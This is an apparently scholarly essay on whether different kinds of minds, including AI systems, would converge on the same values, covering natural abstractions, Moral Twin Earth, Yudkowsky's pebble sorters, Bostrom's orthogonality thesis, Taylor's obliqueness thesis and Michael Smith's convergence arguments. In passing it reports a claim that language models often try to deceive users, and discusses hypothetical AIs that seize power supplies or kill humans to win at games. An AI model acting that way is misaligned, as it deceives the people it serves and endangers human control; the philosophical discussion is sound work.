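De Blanc notes that humans face such crises too. One reader of the 2026 dialogue discussed below asks whether the Aztecs, who believed that human sacrifice supported the gods, had different values from ours or only different beliefs about the world. If an Aztec wanted to support the gods only so that the world would continue, learning that they did not exist would remove his reason for sacrifice. If he valued supporting them for its own sake, he would have a final preference about beings that do not exist, and he could not learn what to want instead from any fact about the world.

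### Whether any capable mind would form a concept of good

Translation would be easier if every capable mind shared some concepts. John Wentworth calls a concept a natural abstraction if very different learners would all arrive at it because it summarises a real pattern efficiently. There is some evidence that separately trained AI models form similar internal representations. "Tree" is a plausible example of a natural abstraction, but it is much less clear whether "good" is one.

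In *Dialogue*, a conversation published in 2026, an AI safety researcher who writes as Davidad argues that one kind of mind can understand what another values. He believes that between GPT-4 (2023) and Claude Opus 4.5 (2025), the leading language models stopped merely mirroring human values and began to grasp what it means to be good. He thinks the most efficient way for a system to become strategically capable is to learn nearly all human concepts and then look for more coherent versions of them. He agrees that the models often try to deceive their users, and he does not claim that they reliably behave well. He compares them to a calculus student who understands differentiation but still makes mistakes in the exam.

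Gabriel, his partner in the conversation, answers that neither humans nor language models have discovered such a concept. He argues that our moral judgments work in familiar situations and fail badly outside them. If we had discovered what goodness is, we would be able to say which constitutions are better, or what to do about abortion and embryo selection. Davidad tries to answer some of these questions, and the two soon disagree. He says that abortion in the first few weeks has almost no moral weight. Gabriel objects that it has weight for many people, and Davidad agrees that it is not neutral.

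Davidad and Gabriel's most useful exchange is about integrals, the mathematical tool for finding areas and volumes. Davidad points out that people could calculate the area of a circle many centuries before anyone defined an integral, and he expects aliens would have mostly the same techniques. He suggests that morality might be at a similarly early stage, and cites rights to life and property, the rule of law and animal welfare as problems on which we have made progress. Gabriel replies that if morality were like integration, we would have a standard definition of it and settled solutions to whole classes of moral problems. He argues that the rights Davidad mentions come with so many qualifications that we evidently don't understand them.

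Davidad's evidence comes largely from long conversations with the models. He says question-and-answer tests do not capture the concept at all, but people with more than a thousand hours of experience can get a good sense of a new model in about two hours. Gabriel distrusts this because anyone who spends that long with a system will come to share its associations and tastes. He also finds that models give contradictory answers to moral questions depending on the phrasing. Davidad makes one prediction that others can check, which is that much of the confusion about classic moral dilemmas will have dissolved by 2032.

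I think Gabriel's strongest point is that a language model can more easily understand our understanding of good than good itself. The models learned from human writing, so their fluency with the concept shows that a very different kind of system can learn it from us, but it is weak evidence that a mind that had never met us would form it. One reader suggests that the models do well because language records how human groups have coordinated, and that our morality came from this coordination. That would explain their success without assuming that aliens have the same concept.

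Davidad could reply that aliens have to live together too. He describes the concept as fundamentally about good behaviour among many agents with different interests, and any social species would have a use for something like that. But then it may be a concept of what makes cooperation work, and an agent could master that concept to exploit cooperators. Another reader has a related worry that a model may know what good means without caring about it.

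### Disagreeing or talking past each other

If two kinds of mind did form different concepts, would they be disagreeing when one called an action right and the other called it wrong? In the early 1990s, Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons devised a thought experiment about this, adapted from Hilary Putnam's Twin Earth. Twin Earth is a planet just like ours except that the liquid people there call "water" is a different substance, XYZ, instead of H₂O. An Earthling who says that water is H₂O does not contradict a Twin Earthling who says that it is XYZ, because they are talking about different liquids.

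Horgan and Timmons imagine a Moral Twin Earth, where people also have words spelled "right" and "wrong", which they use to decide what to do and to judge each other. Suppose that our use of "right" ultimately tracks the consequences of actions, while theirs tracks whether actions fulfil certain duties, perhaps because they feel guilt more readily and sympathy less. Richard Boyd and other moral realists held that a moral word refers to whatever property regulates its use in this way. If so, a Twin Earthling who calls it wrong to break a promise in order to help several strangers does not contradict an Earthling who calls it right. Horgan and Timmons find this incredible, because it seems obvious to them that the two disagree about what is right.

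Stevenson's distinction can explain why the Earthling and the Twin Earthling seem to disagree. One favours breaking the promise and the other opposes it, so they disagree in attitude even if their words refer to different properties. Janice Dowell argues in *The Metaethical Insignificance of Moral Twin Earth* (2016) that our intuitions about what words mean in an imaginary language are poor evidence, since nobody is a competent speaker of it. Opposed attitudes would not be enough for Davidson, who thinks a dispute over values is genuine only where shared criteria determine who is right.

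Yudkowsky's story *Sorting Pebbles Into Correct Heaps* (2008) gives a more extreme example, a species that cares above all about sorting pebbles into correct heaps. The creatures cannot say what makes a heap correct, though they argue and even fight about it. The reader soon notices that the correct heaps are those with a prime number of pebbles. A heap of 91 might look correct until somebody arranged it in 7 rows of 13, which shows that 91 is not prime.

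We would understand Yudkowsky's pebble sorters, who value prime-numbered heaps, very well. We could predict their verdicts and even correct them by finding factors they had missed, but we would feel no urge to build heaps. This is a problem for the view that understanding a value always requires sharing it, although primeness is easy to understand because it has a simple definition that does not mention anyone's concerns. Yudkowsky holds that we do not disagree with the sorters about what is right, because they are asking which heaps are prime and we are asking a different question. Both of us may have the correct answers. We would still come into conflict with them if we needed their pebbles to build a road.

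The philosopher Matti Eklund gives a reason to think that more is at stake. According to a review of his book *Choosing Normative Concepts*, he focuses on a concept's normative role, which is roughly the part it plays in further reasoning, such as settling what to do and supporting criticism of those who act otherwise. The sorters' "correct" may have the same role for them as "ought" has for us, but apply to entirely different actions. If we criticise a sorter for letting a child drown while he finishes a heap, he can criticise us in the same way for leaving the heap unfinished, and each criticism may be true in the speaker's own terms.

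Eklund (2026), in *Expressivism and Alternative Normative Concepts*, asks what I should do if I know that I ought to do one thing and ought* to do another, where "ought*" is an alternative concept much like "ought". If "should" means "ought", the answer is trivial, and a sorter, who uses "ought*", can give an equally trivial answer. Eklund thinks this is a problem for what he calls ardent realism, the view that reality itself favours certain ways of acting. An ardent realist wants to say that one of the two concepts is the right one to use, but "right" is itself a normative word, and the sorters have their own version of it.

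The realist might reply that our concepts are special in a way we can describe without using normative words. Perhaps "ought" picks out a fundamental feature of reality and "ought*" an arbitrary one. In *Normative Non-Naturalism and the Problem of Authority* (2017), the philosopher Shamik Dasgupta asks why a property should have any authority over us just because it is a basic and irreducible part of the world. Calling the property "goodness" does not explain why we should promote it. If Dasgupta is right, a pebble sorter could accept that human concepts match the structure of reality better than his own and still ask why that should affect which heaps he makes.

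## Whether any argument could persuade every possible mind

In *No Universally Compelling Arguments*, Yudkowsky claims that for any argument, however convincing we find it, some possible mind would not accept it. A better argument than the realist's might still persuade the pebble sorter to change his heaps. But if Yudkowsky is right, a strong argument is never enough to make minds converge, because they must also have something in common that makes the argument work on them.

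### Minds as physical systems

Yudkowsky's reasoning has two premises and a conclusion:

1. A mind is a physical system, and each of its beliefs, conclusions and decisions is something that happens in that system.
2. For any physical system that responds to an argument by accepting it, one could specify another system that receives the same argument and responds differently.
3. No argument, therefore, moves all possible minds.

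Yudkowsky illustrates the second premise with a mind in which a transistor puts out +3 volts when it accepts some argument. We could build a nearly identical mind with a trapdoor under the transistor. At the same moment, a little grey man climbs out and sets the output to −3 volts, so this mind does not accept the argument. The design is silly but physically possible, because we build the man into it. For the argument to persuade the second mind too, something that nobody built would have to appear and stop him. He concludes that "compulsion is not a property of arguments; it is a property of minds".

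Yudkowsky also argues from the number of possible minds. If we consider only minds that we could specify in a trillion bits or less, a claim about all of them has two to the trillionth power chances to be false. This argument is much less convincing on its own, because some claims are true of every mind in that collection, such as the claim that a trillion bits are enough to specify it. A large number of cases makes a universal claim doubtful only if the cases can differ in the relevant way, and he needs the example of the grey man to show that they can.

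He thinks people resist the conclusion because they imagine a ghost in the machine, a core of pure reasonableness that any valid argument would convince. They picture an artificial intelligence reading its code, deciding that the code is unreasonable, and refusing to follow it. But there is no AI apart from the code to do the reading. Programmers could write an AI that reviews its own code, but it would use whatever standards they had given it.

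Yudkowsky says that if we removed every assumption from a mind to find the ghost, an impartial judge, we would be left with a rock. Even learning from experience requires assumptions. Suppose someone draws four red balls and one white ball from a barrel. Laplace's rule of succession, which adds one to the number of red balls and two to the number of draws, gives a probability of 5/7 that the next ball will be red. Yudkowsky points out that another mind could obey the same laws of probability and arrive at 2/7. For example, a mind that had been certain from the start that the barrel held six balls of each colour would arrive at 2/7, since two red and five white would be left. A mind with no prior beliefs about the barrel could not arrive at any figure.

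### Why moral argument may still work on people

Yudkowsky does not conclude that moral argument is useless. In *The Meaning of Right*, he proposes that when a person calls something right, the word stands for an enormous computation that considers whether people survive, are happy and control their own lives, along with much else. The computation also includes the arguments that would change her mind, so her present values only approximate it. She cannot write it down, but she uses it constantly. If a pill made her want to kill people, killing would still not be right, because "right" refers to the computation and not to whatever she wants at the time. In Gibbard's terms, she treats her morality as an ideal.

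On this account, two people who argue about what is right are comparing estimates of what they would believe if they knew all the empirical facts and had a million years to think. Yudkowsky expects those beliefs to overlap a good deal among people with ordinary brains, because they share a psychology and rely on the same intuitions about symmetry and simplicity when they argue. If three people quarrel over a pie they found, for example, each is bound to think of dividing it into thirds. He therefore doubts that we can call any present disagreement between such people unresolvable, even one that seems to be about values. Arguing with a psychopath who wants the whole pie would be dangerous, though it might work. Arguments about what is right would not persuade a mind that wanted only to maximise the number of paperclips.

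This restricted conclusion is more useful than the general one, but it needs separate support. The grey man example shows that some minds would reject our arguments, but not whether people would accept them. To argue that people would, Yudkowsky relies on the case for a common human psychology, but people who share a psychology could still weigh the same considerations differently. The Machiguenga may well have thought of an equal split, yet they offered much less than half in the bargaining experiments. If two people's computations did differ, they would be asking different questions when they asked what was right, just as Yudkowsky thinks we and the pebble sorters are.

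### Arguments in mathematics and science

If the lack of a universally compelling moral argument proved that morality is only a matter of opinion, as some people think, the same reasoning would apply to every subject, including logic. In a dialogue by Lewis Carroll, a tortoise accepts A, and accepts that if A is true then B is true, but declines to accept B. Achilles adds the premise that anyone who accepts the first two must accept B. The tortoise accepts that too and still declines to accept B, so Achilles needs another premise, and so on without end.

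A mind could also reject ordinary learning from experience. It might believe that the more often something has happened, the less likely it is to happen again. If we told it that this belief had always led to wrong predictions, it would count those failures as evidence for the belief. The Earth would still be old, even though we could not use geological evidence to persuade such a mind of it.

The argument therefore cannot refute moral realism by itself, and Yudkowsky does not seem to intend it to, since he applies it to the claim that the sky is blue as well as to the claim that murder is wrong. But it does undermine the inference from realism alone to convergence, because there could be moral facts that some minds would never accept.

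However, a realist should not rely too heavily on the comparison with science. A mind that expects the opposite of what it has observed will keep failing to get what it wants, whatever that is, but one that wants paperclips and rejects morality need not fail at anything it cares about.

### Minds that reason well

People who think that a mathematical proof should convince everyone mean everyone who reasons well enough. Some restriction of this kind seems fair. A mind that does not want to die, but concludes that it should drink something because it knows the drink is poisonous, will soon die. Some arguments in mathematics and science may persuade nearly all minds that can function in a complicated world.

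To extend this to morality, we would have to show that minds that reject moral arguments reason badly or do not last. But we can describe an effective agent that rejects them and does neither. Suppose a program estimates how many paperclips would result from each action open to it, and takes the action with the highest estimate. Evidence and logic will improve its estimates. Telling it that it ought to stop will have no effect unless stopping would lead to more paperclips. We could refuse to call this good reasoning, but that would guarantee convergence by definition, as Sobel warned.

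A follower of Kant could reply that calling a moral argument "universally compelling" means that every rational mind is committed to its conclusion, not that every mind will accept it. Any mind that rejects the conclusion contradicts itself. The grey man is not a counterexample to this claim, because the claim allows that we could build a mind that contradicts itself. But the Kantian has to show where the contradiction is, and it is not obvious how a program that predicts accurately and acts on its predictions would contradict itself.

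### Minds that are likely to exist

Even if every argument fails to persuade some possible mind, an argument might still persuade most possible minds, or all the minds that will ever exist. What counts as "most" depends on how we weight the minds. One common method halves a mind's weight for each additional bit needed to describe it. If it took 20 extra bits to describe the grey man, a mind that contained him would have about a millionth of the weight of the same mind without him, which makes such minds look like rare exceptions. But weighting by simplicity need not favour morality, since it may take far fewer bits to describe a desire for paperclips than to describe everything that people care about.

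Also, no one will choose an AI at random from all possible minds. Its builders will presumably want it to reason well and respond to arguments, which makes some designs much more likely than others. But they might fail, and produce a system that is very good at achieving goals yet not open to persuasion about which goals to have. To judge how likely that is, we would have to know how intelligence and goals are related, which Yudkowsky's argument does not establish.

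### Bostrom's orthogonality thesis

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the best-known answer in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). His orthogonality thesis is that "more or less any final goal" could in principle go with "more or less any level of intelligence". He describes intelligence and final goals as orthogonal axes, meaning that an agent's position on one does not determine its position on the other. By intelligence, he means roughly the ability to predict events, make plans and find the means to an end.

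He includes "more or less" because there are exceptions. A very simple system might not have enough memory to hold a complicated goal. An intelligent mind that urgently wanted to be stupid and could alter itself might not stay intelligent for long.

Bostrom's main reason for the thesis is that an agent can search for the best plan to achieve any goal. Yudkowsky has similarly supported it by arguing that if aliens offered us a million dollars for every paperclip we made, we would have no special difficulty working out how to make a lot of them. A mind that wanted paperclips for their own sake could presumably reason the same way.

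Bostrom also thinks we underestimate how varied minds can be, because we are used to human beings. The philosopher Hannah Arendt and the comedian Benny Hill seem very different to us, but their brains had nearly the same structure. He would not be surprised if an alien species cared about food, injury and its offspring, since it would have evolved. An artificial mind need not care about any of these. It might want only to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay, and Bostrom expects that such a mind would be easier to build than one with human values.

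Hume's view that beliefs cannot motivate anyone without a desire would support the thesis, because an agent could then learn any fact without acquiring a new goal. But Bostrom does not rely on Hume, and describes three ways the thesis could be true even if some beliefs motivate on their own. An agent might have other desires strong enough to override those beliefs. It might become extremely intelligent without ever forming them. Or it might be so alien that it had nothing we would recognise as beliefs and desires.

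Moral facts that necessarily motivated everyone who fully understood them would not refute the thesis either, because an agent might plan very well but lack the faculty needed to understand them. Bostrom makes the same distinction with an example from the British philosopher Derek Parfit, of a man who cares about his future pain except when it will fall on a Tuesday. Parfit considers this preference irrational, and Bostrom can agree, as long as the man could still be very good at getting what he wants.

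These replies make the thesis hard to refute, but they also show how limited it is. Bostrom's definition of intelligence excludes moral insight, so a defender of convergence could accept the thesis and still hold that minds with more than this kind of intelligence would come to agree.

Human examples add little evidence. *Orthogonality Analysis and Metaethics* cites a few brilliant scientists who behaved very badly, including the mathematician Ted Kaczynski, who killed people with letter bombs, and Shirō Ishii, who ran Japan's biological warfare programme. These cases show that great intelligence does not guarantee good conduct in humans. But they are too few to show that intelligence and conduct vary independently, and they are poor evidence about other kinds of mind because the scientists were all human.

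### Possible and likely combinations

Bostrom says in a footnote that his thesis concerns what is logically possible, and that it might be hard in practice to give a superintelligent agent any particular goal. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* argues that people often defend this modest claim and then reason as if it showed what AI will probably be like, which makes hostile AI seem more likely than the argument warrants. This criticism is fair, because showing that a superintelligence could want only paperclips doesn't establish how likely that is.

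Some versions of the thesis claim more. *Arguing Orthogonality, published form* defends the view that if humans can build AI of human-level intelligence, they can build it with an extremely broad range of goals, and that the same is true of any superintelligence they could build. If so, the strange combinations would be practical as well as possible, but we still would not know which goals the builders will choose or whether they will succeed in instilling them.

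Others think the paperclip maximiser is unrealistic because of how minds arise. According to *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026), perception, learning and reasoning evolved to serve an organism's needs, so evolved intelligence is never free of values. That is a good reason to doubt that intelligence and goals vary freely among evolved creatures. But Bostrom already expects aliens to have motives typical of evolved creatures, and his thesis is about artificial minds, which need not have evolved.

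### Two senses of intelligence

People who fear that AI could destroy humanity often combine the orthogonality thesis with the claim that we may build a superintelligent AI that we cannot control. Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, argue that the two claims use "intelligence" in different senses. They think the orthogonality thesis is true of instrumental intelligence, the ability to achieve whatever goals one has been given, but that a machine that escaped our control would need general intelligence. General intelligence is the whole range of human mental abilities or better, including the ability to reflect on one's goals and revise them.

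Müller and Cannon compare a foot soldier with a general. The soldier finds ways to carry out his orders, while the general has to keep reconsidering what the problem is, and may decide to lose a battle in order to win the war. Similarly, an adult playing chess with a small child may decide that the point is for both of them to enjoy the game, and let the child win. A chess program that took over the world's power supply to improve its play would also have to think beyond the game. Müller and Cannon ask why a program that could do this wouldn't also consider whether chess was worth it.

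Müller and Cannon imagine a superintelligence that plays Go. Those who warn about AI suppose that it could realise that it cannot win if somebody turns it off, or that killing all humans would improve its chances, but they do not suppose that it could realise that some things matter more than winning at Go. Müller and Cannon find this distinction arbitrary.

The mathematician Olle Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replies that considering a thought is different from concluding that it is true. A more intelligent agent is less likely to conclude that the moon is made of green cheese. If "better" means only "leads to more wins" to the Go-playing program, then by its standards keeping a promise is no better than breaking it when the number of wins is the same. The program could fully understand the claim that keeping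 the promise is better and reject it because it was intelligent.

Häggström also explains why reflection might leave a final goal unchanged. Suppose a paperclip maximiser wonders whether it should preserve ecosystems instead. It needs some criterion for comparing the two goals, and the only one it has is the number of paperclips. It will usually keep its present goal, because doing so leads to more paperclips. An exception is if a more powerful AI threatens to smash the maximiser and every paperclip it finds, but offers to maintain a heap of 10¹⁷ paperclips if the maximiser adopts ecosystem preservation as its goal. The maximiser would then change its final goal because the change would lead to more paperclips.

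This answers the charge that the line is arbitrary, if the agent really has a single fixed goal by which it judges everything. *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* accepts that many strange minds are possible but denies that we may simply assume that a stupid goal would survive open-ended reflection. Häggström admits that his reasoning is somewhat circular, because it assumes that such stable goals are possible. Müller and Cannon rely heavily on the fact that humans revise their goals. But the adult who lets the child win presumably cared about the child before the game began, so she may only be deliberating from what she already wants, as Williams described.

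Häggström thinks morality could reliably change a superintelligence's goals only if objective moral facts exist, any sufficiently intelligent agent can learn them, and learning them makes the agent act on them. He calls this combination the Moral Realism Tall Order. He is sceptical of it but does not rule it out.

He adds a suggestion from Stuart Armstrong, who pictures an agent's goal as moving through a space of possible goals while the agent reflects. The goal could settle almost anywhere if the orthogonality thesis is right, but in only one place if the Tall Order is met. There might also be a moderate number of places where it could settle, in which case an agent's starting point would influence where it ended up without permanently fixing its goal.

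### Goals that change with intelligence

Jessica Taylor, who writes on AI and rational agency, defends an intermediate view in *The Obliqueness Thesis*. She accepts that greater intelligence would not bring every agent to the same final goals. But she rejects what Yudkowsky calls the strong form of the orthogonality thesis, according to which it is no harder to make an intelligent agent that pursues a given goal than the goal itself requires. She takes this to imply that the length of an agent's code is roughly

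length of code for its intelligence + length of code for its goal + a constant.

Taylor thinks that some goals fit one level of intelligence better than another, which the formula rules out. An agent that wants paperclips needs a model of the world that includes paperclips, and she suspects that they would seem a less natural category to a mind that understood physics much better than we do. De Blanc's work shows how an agent might translate its old goal into new terms, but Taylor doubts that any such translation will be satisfactory. A goal may also be easier to specify if it reuses concepts that the agent already needs for thinking.

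She also argues that we cannot cleanly separate an agent's values from its beliefs. Suppose an agent thinks rain and sun are equally likely. Taking an umbrella is worth 6 to it in rain and 2 in sun, and leaving the umbrella is worth 0 in rain and 5 in sun. A second agent thinks the chance of rain is 3/4. Taking the umbrella is worth 4 to it in either weather, and leaving it is worth 0 in rain and 10 in sun. Both get an expected value of 4 for taking the umbrella and 2.5 for leaving it, so they make the same choice for different reasons. Taylor infers that if beliefs change with intelligence, values probably do too. She reasonably regards this as one of her weaker arguments, because an agent's values could still be fixed even if we couldn't identify them from its choices.

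Taylor's best model of the intermediate view is logical induction, a method for estimating the probability of mathematical statements before anyone has proved them. It sets the probabilities through a market in which programs bet against one another and a theorem prover settles the bets. Some statements can never be settled, and the method may end up giving them almost any probability. But its probabilities become more consistent with one another as it runs, so its estimates for these statements change, though they do not all have to reach the same answer. Taylor suggests that values may similarly change with further thought without all having to converge.

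She finds some support in human experience. People who have long thought about risk or personal identity tend to give up preferences that treat similar cases differently. This is suggestive, but those people share a human psychology, and those who enjoy such reasoning may be unusually willing to follow it. Taylor guesses that intelligence comes close to determining values, though she admits she is unsure what question her guess answers. Wei Dai replied that the choice of which values to give superintelligences would matter just as much if they could still end up with different values, only some of which matched ours.

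Taylor's argument is most convincing about the form of an agent's preferences. An agent that prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A will pay a little for each exchange until it is back where it started with less money. An intelligent agent would probably notice this and reverse one of the three preferences. Its favourite becomes B if it reverses the first, C if it reverses the second, and A if it reverses the third. Two agents could therefore start with the same circular preferences, correct the same mistake, and end up wanting different things.

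## Whether fully rational agents would want the same things

Kant is the best-known defender of a standard that applies to every rational mind, whatever it starts out wanting. In the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), he claims that the moral law binds rational beings because they are rational. He argues that the command not to lie applies to all of them, so it cannot be based on human nature or the circumstances of human life. Hume had told Hutcheson that morality would apply to every rational creature only if it was based on reason, and Kant thought it was.

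Kant thought that desires come from a creature's particular nature, so rational beings need not all desire the same things. In his late *Anthropology*, he imagined rational beings on another planet who could think only aloud. Unless they were as pure as angels, he wrote, it is hard to see how they could live together in peace. They would be bound by the same moral law as we are, even though their temptations would be different.

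To find out what the moral law requires, an agent asks whether she could will that everyone act on her principle. Kant's example is a man who needs money and borrows it by promising to repay, knowing he can't. If everyone in need did this, nobody would believe such promises, so his plan works only because most people don't do the same.

This looks like the contradiction that a Kantian needs to find in an agent that rejects morality. But a program that wants only paperclips could agree that false promises would stop working if everyone made them, and still make them for as long as they work. It contradicts itself only if it must act on principles that it could will for everyone. Kant held that a rational will must do so, because a genuine reason holds for every rational being in the same position, whatever that being wants. Hume's followers deny that such reasons exist. Smith (2024), in *Rethinking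 the Moral Problem*, accepts something close to Kant's conclusion but admits that he does not understand the argument well enough to evaluate it.

### Advice from one's rational self

In *The Moral Problem* (1994), Michael Smith proposed that what a person has reason to do is what she would want herself to do if she were fully rational. As Dalsotto explains in *Is convergence in desires possible?* (2018), the idea is that someone who doesn't know what to do should ask an adviser who is better placed than she is and knows her well, and nobody fits that description better than her own fully rational self.

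This rational self gives advice rather than an example to copy. Suppose a man wants only pleasure and freedom from pain. In his place, his rational self would eat an apple instead of chocolate, because the apple brings more pleasure in the long run. But the man craves the chocolate and can resist it only by pinching himself hard. If the pain of the pinch would outweigh the apple's extra pleasure, his rational self would advise him to eat the chocolate.

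For Smith, a fully rational person has the facts right, thinks clearly, and tries to justify her desires systematically, by looking for general desires that would unify her particular ones and giving up those that do not fit. *Converging on values* (Hubin 1999) describes a case that fits Smith's view well. Two people want their friends to flourish but have no such wish for strangers. They look for a difference between friends and strangers that they are willing to call relevant, find none, and come to want everyone to flourish.

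Smith claimed that reasons exist only if this process would lead all fully rational agents to the same desires about what to do in any given circumstances. He argued that people who discuss reasons take themselves to be talking about the same thing, and that they would talk past each other if "a reason" meant something different for each speaker. He also argued that a person's initial desires are arbitrary, since she might have had quite different ones, and that something arbitrary cannot justify what she does.

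The agreement therefore has to include every possible rational being. As Smith explains, if everyone who actually exists happened to want only for the world to contain as much pleasure as possible, their agreement would be arbitrary too, because other possible beings could have agreed on something else.

In 1994 Smith was hopeful that rational agents would converge. Moral argument tends to produce agreement, he wrote, and the best explanation is that people are converging on moral truths that are far from obvious but that they can discover by reflection alone. People already share words such as "courage" and "brutality", which would be useless unless they agreed about a good deal. Some past disputes looked as deadlocked as today's and ended partly through argument, and some of today's may continue only because people have not debated them freely and rationally.

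### Reasons without agreement

Sobel rejects both of Smith's arguments that reasons require convergence. People who want different things can still be right or wrong about what a third person has reason to do, so they are already talking about the same thing.

As for arbitrariness, Smith might mean that people could not take their own desires seriously if they thought them arbitrary, but Hume's followers think their desires are arbitrary and still take them seriously. Or he might mean that arbitrary desires cannot justify anything, but Hume's followers deny this. A person who likes chocolate ice cream has a reason to order it, even though someone could be fully rational without liking it. Sobel sees nothing confused in the idea that all of a person's reasons are like this, including those that come from her projects and commitments.

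Sobel also asks us to imagine someone who deliberates exactly as Smith recommends and then learns that other rational agents have arrived at different desires. On Smith's view, she would have no reason to do anything, not even to avoid pain, which is very hard to believe. Smith could claim instead that this person loses only the reasons on which rational agents disagree, but her reason to avoid pain would still depend on what every other possible mind wants. Smith also requires rational agents to agree on personal ideals, such as always dressing well, as well as on morals, which makes agreement even less likely.

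Sobel also finds the historical evidence unconvincing. He argues that much past agreement came from faulty arguments, a shared upbringing, or dissenters being unable to speak up. Shared words like "brutality" show that people already agreed, not that argument made them agree. Smith needs cases in which peoples with radically different desires and moral vocabularies came to agree because of facts and logic. Smith also endorsed Parfit's remark that ethics without religion is too young for us to predict whether everyone will come to agree. But this suggests that religion shaped most earlier moral argument, and if it did, past agreement is weak evidence of what people would conclude without it.

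Dalsotto shares these doubts and concludes that Smith's theory is an error theory, a view on which all claims about what we have reason to do are false. This follows only if Smith was right that such claims require universal agreement. Hubin prefers to drop that requirement and let a person's reasons depend on her own desires, which seems to give up less.

### How good reasoning could drive agents apart

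Hubin allows that facts can affect final preferences. Someone who loves dangerous sports for their own sake may learn that the sports frighten her family, and may try to lose the desire. But she does so because she cares more about her family than about the thrill, so, as Williams would say, she is still deliberating from what she already wants.

He contrasts her with someone who wants, for its own sake, that other people suffer and die. Giving this person more facts and more time to unify his desires would not obviously bring him closer to wanting other people to flourish. Perhaps no human being is like this, or perhaps anyone like this also has ordinary desires that argument could appeal to. Hubin calls that a lucky fact about human nature. People may also be inclined to seek consensus with those they live among, whatever that consensus is. So even if all human beings did come to agree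 after careful reflection, their shared human nature might explain the agreement, rather than their rationality.

Reflection could even increase disagreement. Suppose you and I both favour an income tax whose rate rises with income, but I want it to rise slightly faster. We each learn the relevant facts and look for the principle behind our view. I may become a radical egalitarian, and you may come to favour a free market with hardly any taxes. We would disagree much more than before, although neither of us had reasoned badly.

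Even one person's reflection need not lead to a single result. Hubin imagines someone who likes strawberries, raspberries and oranges but not blackberries or tangerines. He asks why a tidier set of desires would be any better justified, since it is unclear what mistake this person is making. He also claims that there may be several equally good ways to tidy a set of desires, which the same example can illustrate.

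| Fruit | Original desires | "Berries, not citrus" | "All of these fruits" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strawberries | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Raspberries | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Blackberries | No | Yes | Yes |
| Oranges | Yes | No | Yes |
| Tangerines | No | No | Yes |

Each of the two principles changes two of the person's original desires, so neither stays closer to them. Two people with identical tastes could adopt different principles without error and end up disagreeing about every citrus fruit on the list. Preferring the second principle because it is simpler would require explaining why simplicity should decide what a person wants. Smith could not answer that one of the results is correct, because on his theory a desire is correct only because rational agents would converge on it.

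### Two parents and one life preserver

Convergence is also hard to reconcile with the special reasons people have to help those close to them. In an example from *The Moral Problem*, two strangers are drowning on one side of a beach and your child is drowning on the other. Smith accepts that "that's my child" can justify saving one life instead of two. He thinks rational agents could agree about this, since each could accept that anyone in such a position has a reason to save their own child.

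Nathan Howard (2024), in *Convergence and the Agent's Point of View*, adds a second parent. Your child and mine are both drowning, and there is only one life preserver. Smith also held that what we have reason to do is what it is desirable that we do, and that what is desirable is the same for everybody. If my reason makes it more desirable to save my child and yours makes it more desirable to save your child, then each rescue is more desirable than the other, which is a contradiction. Calling the two rescues equally desirable would avoid this, but that is how a bystander would see them, and it leaves out what makes each parent's reason special.

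Howard's solution is that aims can be good, and that how an agent thinks of her aim is part of the aim. Suppose a trick of the light on the waves makes it look as though two children are drowning, yours and a stranger's, when only yours is there. Saving your child and saving "the stranger's child" would be the same event, yet the first aim seems more worthy of your desire. On this view, the aim of saving my child, thought of as mine, is good without qualification, and you can agree that it is. But you cannot adopt it, because only I can think of my child as "mine". Each of us therefore has a special reason to pursue an aim whose value we both recognise.

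This removes the contradiction only if goodness can depend on how somebody thinks of a thing, an idea that Howard says his colleagues find weird. Such agreement may also achieve little, because the parents could agree completely about the value of both aims and still fight over the life preserver, as Francis and Charles fought over Milan.

### What Smith gave up, and his argument from agency

Smith now thinks his original case for convergence fails. He imagines two excellent philosophers, Shinger and Shcanlon, whose names play on those of Peter Singer and T. M. Scanlon. Each carefully considers the other's premises and rejects them on grounds that satisfy him. Shinger ends up with utilitarian desires and Shcanlon with contractualist ones. Contractualists hold, roughly, that morality consists of principles people can justify to one another.

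Smith cannot say which agents are fully rational without saying whose premises are credible. He cannot define credible premises as those that lead to the truth about what is desirable, because he defined what is desirable by what fully rational agents agree on. In 1994 he suggested that people who start from bad premises are guilty of group-think or intellectual arrogance. He now accepts that he could not identify either fault without assuming which conclusions were right.

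Smith has also stopped asking rational agents to agree about everything. Their non-moral desires may differ, and he now thinks this is no cause for worry, because it leaves each of them free to decide how to live. This concedes much of what Sobel said about ice cream and personal ideals. For moral desires, however, Smith offers a new argument that does not begin from anyone's moral beliefs:

1. Some kinds of thing come with a standard for judging their members. A parasite, for example, is better as a parasite the more successfully it feeds off its host. An agent is something that forms beliefs about how to satisfy its desires and acts on them, so agents can also be better or worse at being agents.
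2. An ideal agent does what it has most reason to do, and does so robustly, meaning that it would still do so if things had gone somewhat differently.
3. Suppose, with Hume's followers, that an ideal agent needs only coherent desires, knowledge of the means to satisfy them, and self-control. Two things could still easily stop it. Its desires may change, so that what it does now ruins its later plans, and other agents may interfere with it.
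4. Now suppose that every ideal agent also has two strong final desires: that all agents be able to gain knowledge and satisfy their desires, and that it not interfere with any of them as they do so. Both dangers become much smaller.
5. If two accounts of an ideal agent are equally economical, the better one is the one on which such an agent acts more robustly. These two desires therefore belong to being an ideal agent.

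If the argument works, all possible ideal agents want to help one another and not to interfere with one another. Any agent that can understand what it means to be open to criticism for ignoring a reason would then have a reason to help and not to interfere, whatever else it wants. Sharks and human infants are also agents, but they lack that understanding, so Smith does not think they have these reasons.

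In Sobel's terms, this agreement is fairly thin. It does not settle how much agents should help, or what they should do when helping one means interfering with another. Smith accepts this and expects societies to fill in much of the detail by agreeing on rules. Two ideal communities could therefore share both desires but have quite different laws.

The fourth step is more convincing about an agent's own future than about other agents. An agent that wants not to interfere with its later self protects its later plans. But its protection from other agents depends on their desire not to interfere with it, not on its own. A sufficiently powerful agent might act most robustly if everyone else had these desires and it did not. Smith excludes this case by defining an ideal agent as one that lives among other ideal agents, and by counting the lack of either desire as a fault. A follower of Hume could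 fairly ask what justifies these additions, apart from the conclusion they lead to. Smith defers the argument that his account of an ideal agent is the best one.

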